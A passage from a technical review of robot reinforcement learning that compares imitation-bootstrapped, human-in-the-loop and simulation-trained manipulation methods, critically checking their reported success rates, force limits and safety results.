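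Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL) first trains a cloned policy $\mu$ and keeps it available throughout. At each step the critic scores one action from $\mu$ and one from the learning policy $\pi$, and the robot takes the one with the higher score. The Bellman target makes the same choice:

$$y = r + \gamma \max\{\,Q(s',\mu(s')),\; Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\}.$$

If the cloned policy sometimes succeeds, the robot gets its first reward early. The robot can depart from the demonstrations when the critic rates another action higher, so a poor critic can also lead it away from a good demonstration.

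Residual learning keeps the base policy or hand-written controller fixed and learns only a correction to it, $a = a_{\text{base}} + \Delta a$, so exploration stays close to motions that nearly work. A small limit on $\Delta a$ also keeps the arm from straying far, but it rules out solutions that need a quite different motion, such as grasping a mug from the other side.

A pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model starts with the most prior knowledge. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, it often succeeds within its first few attempts, so reinforcement learning only has to raise its success rate. The training method affects how far the final policy can depart from the demonstrations.

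*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches in simulation. ResFiT is a residual method, and TIGER is the paper's own method. The table gives final success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning only | RLPD | IBRL | ResFiT | TIGER with IBRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
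| Moving a can (20) | 70% | 71% | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| Fitting a square nut (100) | 60% | 79% | 91% | 70% | 92% |
| Hanging a tool (150) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 79% |
| Assembly (3) | 70% | 95% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Closing a box (3) | 38% | 94% | 94% | 55% | 94% |
| Pulling with a stick (3) | 25% | 18% | 72% | 30% | 90% |
| Sorting shapes (100) | 10% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 93% |

The residual method learned fastest at first on several tasks. On the can task, it reached 50% success after 15,000 steps, compared with 35,000 for IBRL and 55,000 for RLPD. But it usually finished with a lower success rate than IBRL, which would be expected if the base policy limits it. On the long tool-hanging task, which takes up to 600 steps, RLPD learned nothing even with demonstrations in its buffer. The same table lists IBRL as reaching 50% on this task after 470,000 steps and finishing at 0%, so either its training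 collapsed late or one of the figures is wrong.

TIGER uses the cloned policy to supply a dense reward. Every few steps, the cloned policy predicts a short sequence of actions, and software works out where these would take the gripper. The learning policy then earns a small reward for approaching that pose:

$$m_t = e^{-\lambda_p \lVert p_t - p^g\rVert}\, e^{-\lambda_q \lVert q_t \ominus q^g\rVert}, \qquad r_t^{\text{guide}} = m_{t+1} - m_t,$$

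where $p$ is the gripper's position, $q$ its orientation and $g$ marks the target pose. For one fixed target, these rewards cancel like a potential-based bonus. They do not cancel when the target moves on, so a robot could collect them for following the cloned policy without finishing. Asayesh and colleagues therefore scale them so that a failed episode can earn at most about two thirds of the reward for success. The method assumes that gripper motion is a good measure of progress, which is doubtful for tasks that depend on force.

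### Thirteen thousand insertions

Google X and DeepMind ran the largest early test of demonstrations with sparse rewards on real hardware. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to push three connectors into sockets on the NIST assembly board, a standard set of small-part assembly tasks. Their system, SHIELD, was a modified version of DDPGfD. The robot started with the connector already in its grip, and the reward was 1 for a completed insertion and 0 otherwise.

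They removed the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions, because shaking a plug makes it less likely to enter a narrow socket. The demonstrations and the changes in the policy during training provided enough variety. They also replayed all transitions equally often. Favouring those with a large temporal-difference error had helped on the simulated Fetch tasks, but it consistently hurt performance here. When the plug slipped down beside the socket, the robot had no reward to guide it out, so a person took over and lifted the plug back. About ten such corrections were enough for the robot to succeed.

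SHIELD succeeded in 13,069 of 13,096 trials, or 99.8%, including trials with the socket moved and turned by 45 degrees. The published total implies 27 failures, but the results for individual connectors show only 23, all on the USB plug. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations solved none of the tasks. Two robotics contractors were hired to solve the same board using conventional force control and a spiral search. They had to tune their solutions separately for each connector, and these solutions tolerated much less misalignment than SHIELD.

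A rate of 99.8% means one failure in about 485 insertions. A line that makes one insertion every 10 seconds would stop about every 81 minutes. Luo and colleagues named 99.999% as a target for future work. Success was lower with a metal key and lock, which are less forgiving. It was 92% when the key started up to 1 mm off centre and 87% when it started up to 5 mm off.

In a separate task, the robot trained for 12 hours from 25 demonstrations to plug an HDMI cable into a moving socket. It then succeeded in all 1,637 test episodes, averaging 1.09 seconds. Two people doing the same task by hand averaged 1.04 seconds over 33 attempts.

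The study left safety out of its criteria for industrial use, on the grounds that a suitable low-level controller can provide it at such short range. An impedance controller, for example, lets the arm yield like a spring when it meets resistance. In the HDMI task, limits on the robot's motion, rather than the demonstrations, also protected the equipment. The software allowed only small motions at first and widened the range as the policy became more reliable.

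### HIL-SERL and its imitation baseline

Jianlan Luo also led HIL-SERL, the 2024 system introduced in the first section. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting images to train a success classifier, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to get into trouble, often at first and less as it improves. The system stores these corrections in both the human data buffer and the robot's buffer, but stores the robot's own actions only in the robot's buffer.

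For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning on the same amount of human data. The table gives the results for the computer and furniture tasks.

| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, cloning | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
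| USB plug, with grasp | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable into clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side | 2 h | 77% | 100% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side | 1.75 h | 79% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Whole shelf | – | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – | – |

Assembling the whole shelf shows how errors build up. Each policy in the chain could make two attempts. If those attempts were independent, the cloned policies' separate success rates would predict about 52% success for the whole shelf, well above the actual one success in ten. Presumably the parts did not always end up where the next policy needed them.

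HIL-SERL also had weak results in later tests on tasks other than the two cable tasks mentioned in the first section. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports an average success rate of 58.0% for HIL-SERL over five tasks, with 85% on pressing and 10% on assembly. The paper's own method, PACT, averaged 82.5%. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured HIL-SERL's success rate at 98% on pressing a bell, 36% on pushing a ball and 16% on moving a sandbag. Both groups were promoting competing methods, which they had more reason to tune well than HIL-SERL.

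### RECAP, step by step

RECAP, the method behind the espresso-making VLA π*0.6 from the first section, improves a very large policy without the constant updates of an actor-critic method. The company Physical Intelligence announced it in November 2025, and the paper was presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026.

RECAP uses the reward from the first section, −1 per step with a large penalty for failure. After each batch of attempts, RECAP trains a value function to predict the return from each moment in the recorded episodes. In a successful episode, that return is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function takes in camera images and the instruction, and outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of return.

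The software then calculates the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles the portafilter and the prediction rises to 3,400 steps, the advantage is −450.

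Each recorded action then gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The VLA trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, so failed attempts are useful too. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. By Bayes' rule, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta},$$

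where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ describes the behaviour in the data and $I$ stands for the positive label. At $\beta = 1$ this is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)$, the behaviour that the data contains under positive labels. RECAP can therefore make good actions more common, but it has no deliberate way of finding actions that neither the robot nor a person has tried. Amin and colleagues call its exploration relatively naive.

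During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over after mistakes. The corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues concede that even experts correct inconsistently, that taking over disrupts the robot, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself in the same settings where it had collected the additional data. The paper shows absolute success and throughput (successful completions per hour) in bar charts and gives few exact figures.

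| Task | Time limit | Final success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | above 90% | up 50% over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | below 90% | more than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 s | above 90% | more than doubled |
| Box assembly | 600 s | about 90% for folding and for labelling | fell in the first round, doubled in the second |

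The doubling for laundry and espresso is relative to the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so it measures what the robot's own experience and the corrections added. On the T-shirt task, success was already near its maximum after demonstrations alone, and the gain was mostly in speed. The company reports that the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and worked there for over two hours. If both figures describe the same run, it folded fewer than 25 items an hour.

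The paper also reports that failures fell by about half on the hardest tasks. For espresso, the company's blog post makes the stronger claim that the success rate more than doubled. These claims are inconsistent. A final success rate above 90% means at most 10% of attempts failed, so if failures had halved, the earlier failure rate was at most about 20%. The earlier success rate would then have been at least about 80%, which cannot double.

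RECAP needs much more data than HIL-SERL. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with an operator ready to take over. At up to ten minutes each, the attempts with an operator could take 60 hours of close attention. People also label outcomes and reset the scene. Retraining took an average of 200 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive alternative, RL tokens, which is similar to residual learning. A bottleneck compresses the VLA's internal summary of the scene into one "token". A small actor receives this token and the VLA's proposed actions, and learns to edit those actions while a penalty keeps it close to the proposals. The VLA stays frozen. The method targets only the hardest part of a task, such as the last millimetres of plugging in an Ethernet cable.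 On that task, 15 minutes of robot data within two hours of training reduced the median attempt from 228 time steps to 66. The median for a person steering the arm was 146, and half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every demonstration. These results again come from the developer's own tests.

### Does a correction teach the robot to avoid danger?

An operator who is watching the robot can prevent a collision by taking over. This does not ensure that the policy will later avoid the same collision on its own, and training on the data may make the collision more likely.

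Suppose the robot pushes a plug down beside its socket, and a person lifts it out and completes the insertion. The episode counts as a success. With a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, an action 40 steps before the end gets a value of $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$, even if that action misplaced the plug. The PACT paper argues that this inflated value teaches the policy to repeat the mistake.

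A neural network that has learned a high value for the person's action often gives a high value to the policy's action in the same state too, so the bad push can earn credit before the policy can carry out the rescue itself. In theory this should not happen, because the Bellman target uses the action that the policy would take next, not the one the person took. Luo and colleagues warn of a related problem in HIL-SERL, where repeated long takeovers by the operator that end in success make the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training.

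PACT identifies stretches before a takeover in which a progress model detects declining progress. If the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action than to the person's at the moment of takeover, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets for that stretch. This reduces undeserved credit, but it gives the critic no information about how severe the prevented collision would have been, since the collision never happened.

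OHP-RL, short for "online human preference as guidance", learns from the rejected action as well. At each takeover it stores the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the policy was about to take. It then pulls the policy's current action $\tilde a$ towards the former and away from the latter by minimising

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big).$$

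The gate $\beta(s)$ sets how much the person's choice counts in state $s$. In states with takeovers, its training target is $\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1.

Mo and colleagues show why this can matter in a task where the robot has to press a bell from above. When the policy was trained without the preference term, the robot tried to make contact quickly and often moved sideways near the button. With the term, it came down vertically. The gate was strongest close to the bell, where a sideways approach could tip the bell over.

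But the gate relies on a critic trained only on the success reward. Tipping the bell spoils the task, so the critic can learn to rate the person's action higher. If a fast, hard press works as well as a gentle one and saves time, the critic may rate the hard press higher, and the gate then weakens the person's influence. With critic values between 0 and 1, the target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, so the person's preference always keeps some influence. Still, OHP-RL offers the least protection against damage that doesn't prevent success.

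In another experiment, the operator used every takeover only to steer the arm away from an unsafe region, instead of moving it back near a good path for the task as usual. On the sandbag task, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while SILRI, which partly imitates the corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. Corrections that only protect the robot therefore teach it less about the task, although OHP-RL is less affected.

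Mo and colleagues tested all final policies without human help, which is the right way to find out what the robot has learned. On the sandbag task, some competing methods had kept up with OHP-RL during parts of training, when an operator could step in. Without an operator, four of the five competing methods succeeded in 34% of attempts or fewer. The tests recorded only success and time, so they do not show how often the arm made dangerous contact, even on the bell task, where OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of attempts.

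TIGER's experiments involved no human takeovers, but they did count unsafe events. On two tasks with a real arm, picking up a block and opening a drawer, Asayesh and colleagues recorded every reset after the arm left a defined safety box or triggered a controller fault. Pretraining on demonstrations substantially reduced early resets compared with leaving it out, while a more standard form of pretraining for IBRL brought no similar benefit. Each method had only two training runs, and the count did not cover hard contacts inside the box.

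Their results also show that violation counts can be misleading. IBRL without pretraining had fewer early violations than TIGER without pretraining, partly because it was slower to engage with the task. DSRL, which freezes a cloned policy and learns only which input noise to give it, also had few early violations, but it then succeeded in only 20% of attempts to insert an object into a rotating slot, compared with 90% for TIGER. Researchers therefore need to compare violations between methods at similar success rates.

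Both methods need a lot of human supervision. In PACT's tests, the person controlled the robot for 47.1% of all steps under HIL-SERL and 32.3% under PACT. On the assembly task, the person controlled 56% of the steps in a 143-minute HIL-SERL run, which is about 80 minutes if steps and time are roughly proportional, and the resulting policy succeeded in one of ten attempts. The operator also has to watch the robot the rest of the time and gives no protection while looking away, whereas automatic limits on force and motion don't depend on anyone's attention.

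### What the robot inherits

Prior data can contain bad habits. A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's hesitations along with the grasp, and RECAP marks every correction as positive, including clumsy ones. Reinforcement learning can remove habits that slow the task or cause failures, but a sparse reward provides no signal against habits that do neither, such as dragging a part across a surface and scratching it.

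Demonstrations also cover only some of the situations that matter. For TIGER's rotating-slot task, the 50 demonstrations showed only stationary slots. The cloned policy succeeded in 60% of attempts with a stationary slot and 10% with a rotating one. After about three hours of training on the robot, with the task made harder in stages, TIGER reached 100% and 90%, respectively. It overcame the gap in the demonstrations only because this training included rotating slots.

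Negative transfer, where earlier training makes a new task harder to learn than it would have been from scratch, is difficult to detect under sparse rewards. The obvious control is a learner without prior data, but in the SHIELD study such learners solved nothing, so almost any prior data would look helpful. In another of TIGER's tests, one shared policy averaged 96% over ten simulated tasks, which suggests that the tasks did not interfere badly with each other, although an average can hide a poor result on one task.

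Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, because it changes the same network weights that store older skills. RECAP trains a separate specialist for each task and starts each round from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. They tested each specialist only on its own task, so the results do not show whether the espresso model can still fold a shirt. With RL tokens, the frozen VLA cannot forget during practice, but the whole system's behaviour can still get worse. In the tool-hanging simulation, the cloned policy alone succeeded 50% of the time, while the residual method, which also started from cloning, ended at 25%. Asayesh and colleagues also saw a temporary drop in performance on the real arm when TIGER moved from pretraining to practice.

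### Is imitation enough?

Cloning needs no reward, so the robot can't exploit a faulty success judge, and it doesn't have to fail hundreds of times to learn. Cloning reached a 95% success rate on HIL-SERL's cable clip task. On TIGER's ten shared tasks, raising the number of demonstrations from 10 to 50 per task increased cloning's success rate from 80% to 91% and TIGER's from 95% to 96%, so the benefit of adding reinforcement learning shrank from 15 points to 5.

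Corrections do not seem to be a good substitute for reinforcement learning. HG-DAgger, which imitates both the demonstrations and the corrections, succeeded in 64%, 26% and 12% of attempts on the three OHP-RL tasks, compared with 100%, 70% and 68% for OHP-RL. RECAP also performed worse on T-shirts and shorts when Amin and colleagues left out the robot's unassisted attempts but kept the corrections.

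The case for reinforcement learning is strongest for tight insertions and for speed. In HIL-SERL's comparison, it succeeded at inserting the memory card in 100% of trials, against 29% for a policy cloned from demonstrations, and it can produce faster motions than any in the demonstrations. But the comparison gave both methods the same number of human episodes, not the same amount of human time. An operator who supervises 90 minutes of training on the memory card could instead record several hundred ten-second demonstrations, even with pauses for resets. A comparison based on human time would give the cloned policy those recordings as well. They would probably narrow the 71-point gap, but the cloned policy would still be no faster than the person steering the arm.

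## Do policies trained in simulation work on real robots?

Demonstrations and corrections take people's time, and every attempt on a real arm risks some damage. Training in simulation avoids both problems. In the invented cube example, the arm needed about 100,000 episodes to succeed once. A simulator running 1,000 copies of the arm at normal speed would finish those episodes in 17 minutes. Schuck and colleagues trained each of their policies in 20 to 90 minutes on a single graphics card.

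Simulation also makes success easy to judge, even with very small parts. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to thread a nut onto a bolt. A threaded nut sits a fraction of a millimetre lower than a loose one, a difference that is hard to measure on a real robot but easy to read off in a simulator.

The exact state can help with learning too. The critic isn't needed once training is over, so it can train on exact positions while the actor gets only the noisy observations that a real robot would have. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) first trained expert policies for stacking odd-shaped objects from exact positions, which was ten times faster than learning from camera images. A second policy then learned to imitate the experts from images. (This is a DeepMind team, not the RoboReward one.)

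Dense rewards are also easy to compute from exact positions, and both of these studies used them. Much of the evidence on transfer therefore comes from policies trained with dense rewards, although Schuck and colleagues' robots and the hindsight experience replay (HER) arm are exceptions.

### Where the simulator is wrong

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies grasping with a robot hand, lists four sources of error: perception, the motors and joints, contact physics, and situations absent from the policy's training.

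Contact is hard to simulate because small differences in shape, stiffness or friction can decide whether a part slides or jams. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) works within this limit by first training a policy on a simplified simulated object, where it learns the finger motions for driving screws. A person then uses those motions to help steer the real robot, and the final policy is trained on recordings of this, which include touch data.

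Motors respond late and imperfectly, and friction in a joint can absorb a small commanded force so that nothing moves. In Lee and colleagues' stacking task, the policy could only command the gripper to open or close. When they allowed graded finger commands, success fell from 71.7% to 66.1% in simulation, but from 67.9% to 20.7% on the real robot. Graded commands probably depend on details of the gripper that the simulator gets wrong. Adding random delays of up to two time steps during training made no clear difference.

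A policy can fail on a real robot if the objects it bumps into have a different mass than they did in simulation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which runs the same tasks in simulation and on a real arm, policies did badly at putting objects in a bin on the real arm, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to push away.

Simulated camera images differ from real ones in lighting, texture and background. *Zero-HLM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, separated the effect of these differences from errors in the simulated motions. It replayed the motions on the physical robot, recorded real images and paired them with the original simulated actions. The results suggested that the actions were usable and that the simulated images were an important part of the difficulty in moving from simulation to real robots.

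### Five trials with a real arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues used HER to train a pick-and-place policy in simulation, where it received the exact position of the box, and then ran it on a physical Fetch robot. On the robot, a separate neural network estimated the box's position from camera images. These estimates contained errors, and the policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors added to its observations, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

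The explanation is plausible, because training only on exact positions does not reward a policy for leaving a margin for error when it closes the fingers. But five trials are too few to show that the policy is reliable. A policy with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about one time in 20. The improvement could also be luck. Three of the ten trials failed, and if the added noise had made no difference, all three failures would still have fallen in the first five trials one time in 12.

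### How large is the drop?

Recent studies report success rates both in simulation and on real robots. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Its policy was trained on simulated demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but it also had to transfer from simulation to a real robot. The table also includes Schuck and colleagues' hardest task and the 2021 stacking results.

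| Policy and task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SimRetract, grasping the retractor | 94% | 90% of 50 trials |
| SimRetract without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% |
| SO-101 Bench, GR00T N1.7 putting one object in a bin | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Zero-HLM, policy trained on simulated data | 39% | 35% |
| Zero-HLM, policy trained on real data | 31% | 40% |
| Schuck and colleagues, rolling a tyre | 98% | 8 of 10 |
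| Lee and colleagues, stacking | 71.7% | 67.9% of 4,000 trials |

The drop in success rate from simulation to real robots ranges from a few points to most of the simulated rate, so no single correction can convert one rate into the other. In SO-101 Bench, every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. In 57 of the 67 episodes whose simulated and real versions ended differently, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. Zero-HLM found no consistent bias toward simulation. Each of its two policies did better in the setting its training data came from, which suggests that some of the advantage seen in simulation comes from testing policies in the setting they were trained on.

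A simulated test can also fail to show which design choices matter. Removing SimRetract's mask, which marks the instrument in the camera image, lowered the success rate by 6 points in simulation and 68 on the real robot. Removing motion smoothing lowered it by 8 points in simulation and 36 on the real robot. A test in the training simulator shares that simulator's errors, so a policy that relies on unrealistic images still passes. SO-101 Bench reports that comparisons between policies carried over from simulation to reality, but across SimRetract's eight versions, success rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot.

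### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization is the usual response to these errors. Write $\Psi$ for the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass and motor strength, and $J(\pi,\Psi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under those settings. Instead of maximising the return for one value of $\Psi$, training maximises an average over a chosen distribution $p(\Psi)$:

$$\max_\pi \int p(\Psi)\, J(\pi,\Psi)\, d\Psi \;\approx\; \max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi,\Psi_i).$$

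The software draws new settings $\Psi_i$ for each episode. The designer hopes that the real robot matches some of the sampled settings closely enough for the policy to work on it.

Noseworthy and colleagues randomized the mass and friction of the parts, the joint friction and the settings of the low-level controller. The policy did not receive these values, but it had contact force measurements and a memory of earlier observations, so it could estimate during an episode how strongly the arm was responding and make smaller movements if necessary. On the real arm, randomization had no significant effect on success in the main tests, but it made success more consistent when the team changed the controller settings.

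A policy with a high average success rate in simulation can still fail often under some conditions. Suppose 5% of the simulated cubes are slippery, and the policy succeeds with 20% of those and 99% of the others. Its average is 95%, but if the real cubes are all slippery, it will succeed only 20% of the time. Training to maximize the average also does little to fix this. Raising success on slippery cubes from 20% to 80% adds only 3 points to the average, so training won't favor the change if it lowers success on the other cubes by more than about 3 points. Combinations of extremes are even rarer. If the simulator draws mass and friction independently, a cube from both the heaviest tenth and the most slippery tenth appears in 1% of episodes.

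Widening the range brings in more such cases but can make the policy too conservative. Suppose a fast grasp takes 20 steps but fails on slippery cubes, using all 50 steps allowed, while a slow grasp takes 30 steps and always works. If 10% of the cubes are slippery, the fast grasp averages 23 steps and is the better choice. If 40% are slippery, it averages 32, so the policy learns the slow grasp and uses it on every cube unless it can detect slipperiness in time. Very wide ranges can also prevent learning. Noseworthy and colleagues found training unstable when the standard deviation of the error in the estimated part position exceeded 2.5 mm, although real errors could reach 5 mm.

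### Choosing the simulator more carefully

In system identification, engineers measure the real robot and objects and adjust $\Psi$ until the simulator reproduces what they observed, so $p(\Psi)$ shrinks towards a single value. This avoids the unnecessary caution that a wide range can cause, but Noseworthy and colleagues object that the tuning is complicated and may need repeating for every new set of parts. *ConCent* (2026) reduces the work by fitting only the contact that matters for the task. It adjusts the objects' contact shapes until the simulator reproduces one real demonstration, then trains a policy in that simulator. One demonstration can't show how contact behaves in situations it doesn't include.

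Adaptive randomization changes the range of simulator settings during training. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya and colleagues, 2019) is the landmark example. Training began with almost no variation, and the software widened the range of each setting once the policy performed well at the edge of that range. This keeps the hardest cases out of early training. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time from scrambles that needed 15 face rotations, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A conventional program chose the rotations, and the policy learned only how to carry them out. In 2026, *Closing the Reality Gap* still described manipulation within the hand as a challenge that simulation had not fully solved.

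Adversarial training replaces random variation with an opponent that looks for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained two policies in turn. The protagonist, with parameters $\theta$, tries to maximise the return, and the adversary, with parameters $\phi$, tries to minimise it:

$$\min_\phi \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \hat a_t, \bar a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t = \hat a_t + \alpha\, \bar a_t.$$

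Here $\hat a_t$ is the protagonist's action, $\bar a_t$ is the adversary's, and $\alpha$ limits how far the adversary can push the joints. Because the adversary looks for the cases where the protagonist does worst, a rare weakness counts for much more than it would in an average.

The task, which used a dense reward, was to turn an object 180 degrees with a robot claw. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts for each disturbance.

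| Disturbance of the joints | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 94% | 82% |
| Random, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 92% | 38% |
| Adversary, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86% | 2% |
| Adversary, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 4% | 0% |

The two policies look identical without a disturbance, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference. Random noise also tests a policy much less severely than an adversary of the same strength. But the adversary has to be beatable, because a protagonist that always loses learns little. Jian and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.6$ for training after many experiments.

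Another experiment, in simulation only, used sparse rewards and hindsight experience replay (HER), with a second arm obstructing the first as it picked up a block. Adversarial training raised success against this opponent from about 30% to 50%, but it didn't help when the second arm moved at random. The protection is specific to the disturbances the adversary can produce, and an adversary that only disturbs the joints doesn't expose the policy to a camera error or a lighter bin.

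### When collisions cost nothing

Simulation is attractive for training because collisions do no damage, but for the same reason nothing teaches the policy to avoid them. A policy that learned in simulation to slam a cube down will do the same on a real arm.

A policy can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulated bin is too heavy, a policy could learn to brace objects against its wall, which would fail when the real bin slides. This resembles reward hacking when the reward is learned. Domain randomization helps against strategies that work only at a particular weight or friction, but not against errors that all the samples share. For example, if nothing in the simulator can break, varying the friction won't teach the robot to be gentle.

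*Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) trained its policy in a simulator where grip force had no effect on the object, so the policy could not learn how hard to squeeze. For fragile objects on the real hand, the team therefore added a rule that stopped the fingers when the contact force reached 1 N.

A policy trained in simulation can succeed on a real robot and still apply too much force. In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a policy pulled a star-shaped peg out of a hole in all 20 real trials, taking about two seconds each time. The peak force averaged 25.65 N, and the arm reversed direction about 49 times per trial, or 25 times a second. This may be harmless to a sturdy peg but might damage a delicate connector. In *InsertAnything* (2026), a policy trained only on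 a simulated hexagonal part succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight unfamiliar real insertion tasks. The training method also reduced peak contact forces when the estimated position of the hole was wrong.

### Did the force limits hold?

FORGE puts a force limit directly into simulated training. The policy receives a threshold $F_{\text{th}}$ as an extra input, and the reward includes a penalty for exceeding it:

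$$-\beta \max\big(0,\ \lVert F_t\rVert - F_{\text{th}}\big),$$

where $F_t$ is the contact force and $\beta$ sets the price per newton. The threshold varies during training, so an operator can choose one later without retraining.

The table compares FORGE on a real Franka arm with a baseline that has no force sensing, force penalty or randomization, and with IndustReal, an earlier method for transferring assembly skills from simulation. Each cell gives the success rate over 45 trials, then the mean and peak force.

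| Task | FORGE | Baseline | IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 84%, 5.5 N, 12.8 N | 64%, 11.8 N, 17.9 N | 82%, 9.5 N, 21.2 N |
| Meshing a gear | 98%, 8.0 N, 15.1 N | 69%, 11.7 N, 18.3 N | 87%, 9.8 N, 20.5 N |
| Threading a nut | 69%, 7.8 N, 14.5 N | 40%, 10.5 N, 17.3 N | 36%, 12.6 N, 22.3 N |

FORGE used less force on every task and never had a lower success rate. Its force penalty also helped the robot succeed, because hard contact makes parts slip. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of the gripper.

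However, the force did not always stay within the limit. In a separate peg test with a threshold of 7.5 N, Noseworthy and colleagues showed that the mean force stayed low as they changed the controller settings. If the threshold was the same in the main peg trials, the average peak of 12.8 N exceeded it by about 70%. A penalty on excess force discourages brief peaks but doesn't prevent them, so a part that breaks at 10 N could still break even when the mean force is low.

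Some tasks also need force. For a snap-fit buckle that required 15 N, the robot started with a force threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt it classified as unsuccessful. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. In the remaining trial it closed at a threshold of 12.5 N, so the arm must have exceeded the threshold. The policy's success check, also trained in simulation, failed to detect two of the ten insertions. On a production line, such an error could lead the robot to push harder on a part that is already in place.

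### Safety penalties that did not transfer

In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) took a dense grasping reward and added penalties for collisions, excessive joint speed and hitting something at more than 250 mm per second. That speed limit comes from the industrial robot standard ISO 10218. They trained one policy with these penalties and one without, then ran both on a real UR5 arm in about 20 tests per scenario. All figures except the successes are averages.

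| On the real arm | No obstacle: ordinary | No obstacle: with penalties | Obstacle: ordinary | Obstacle: with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per episode | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Speed violations per episode | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Force during a collision | 34.9 N | 37.1 N | 24.1 N | 32.0 N |
| Successes | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Successes without a violation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

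In simulation, the two policies broke the speed limit at almost the same rate. On the real arm, the policy trained to respect the limit broke it five to eight times as often as the ordinary one, though it hit the obstacle less often, as it was trained to do. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's physics engine is responsible, since the measures that got worse depend on speed and force. They also suggest that the safety-trained policy touched objects more because it made more successful attempts.

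The paper claims a 2.5-percentage-point advantage on the real arm in success without safety violations, which equals one additional safe grasp. It also rates both policies at safety integrity level 2, a grade from the IEC 61508 standard for how dependably a safety function works. The calculation behind this rating in effect treats every time step as a separate test of the safety function, and it assumes that none of the failures was hazardous. With the penalties, the real arm averaged one violation every 742 steps.

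The arm's software also ignored any command that would exceed the joint speed limit, regardless of what the policy had learned. Some of the commands recorded as speed violations may therefore never have reached the motors.

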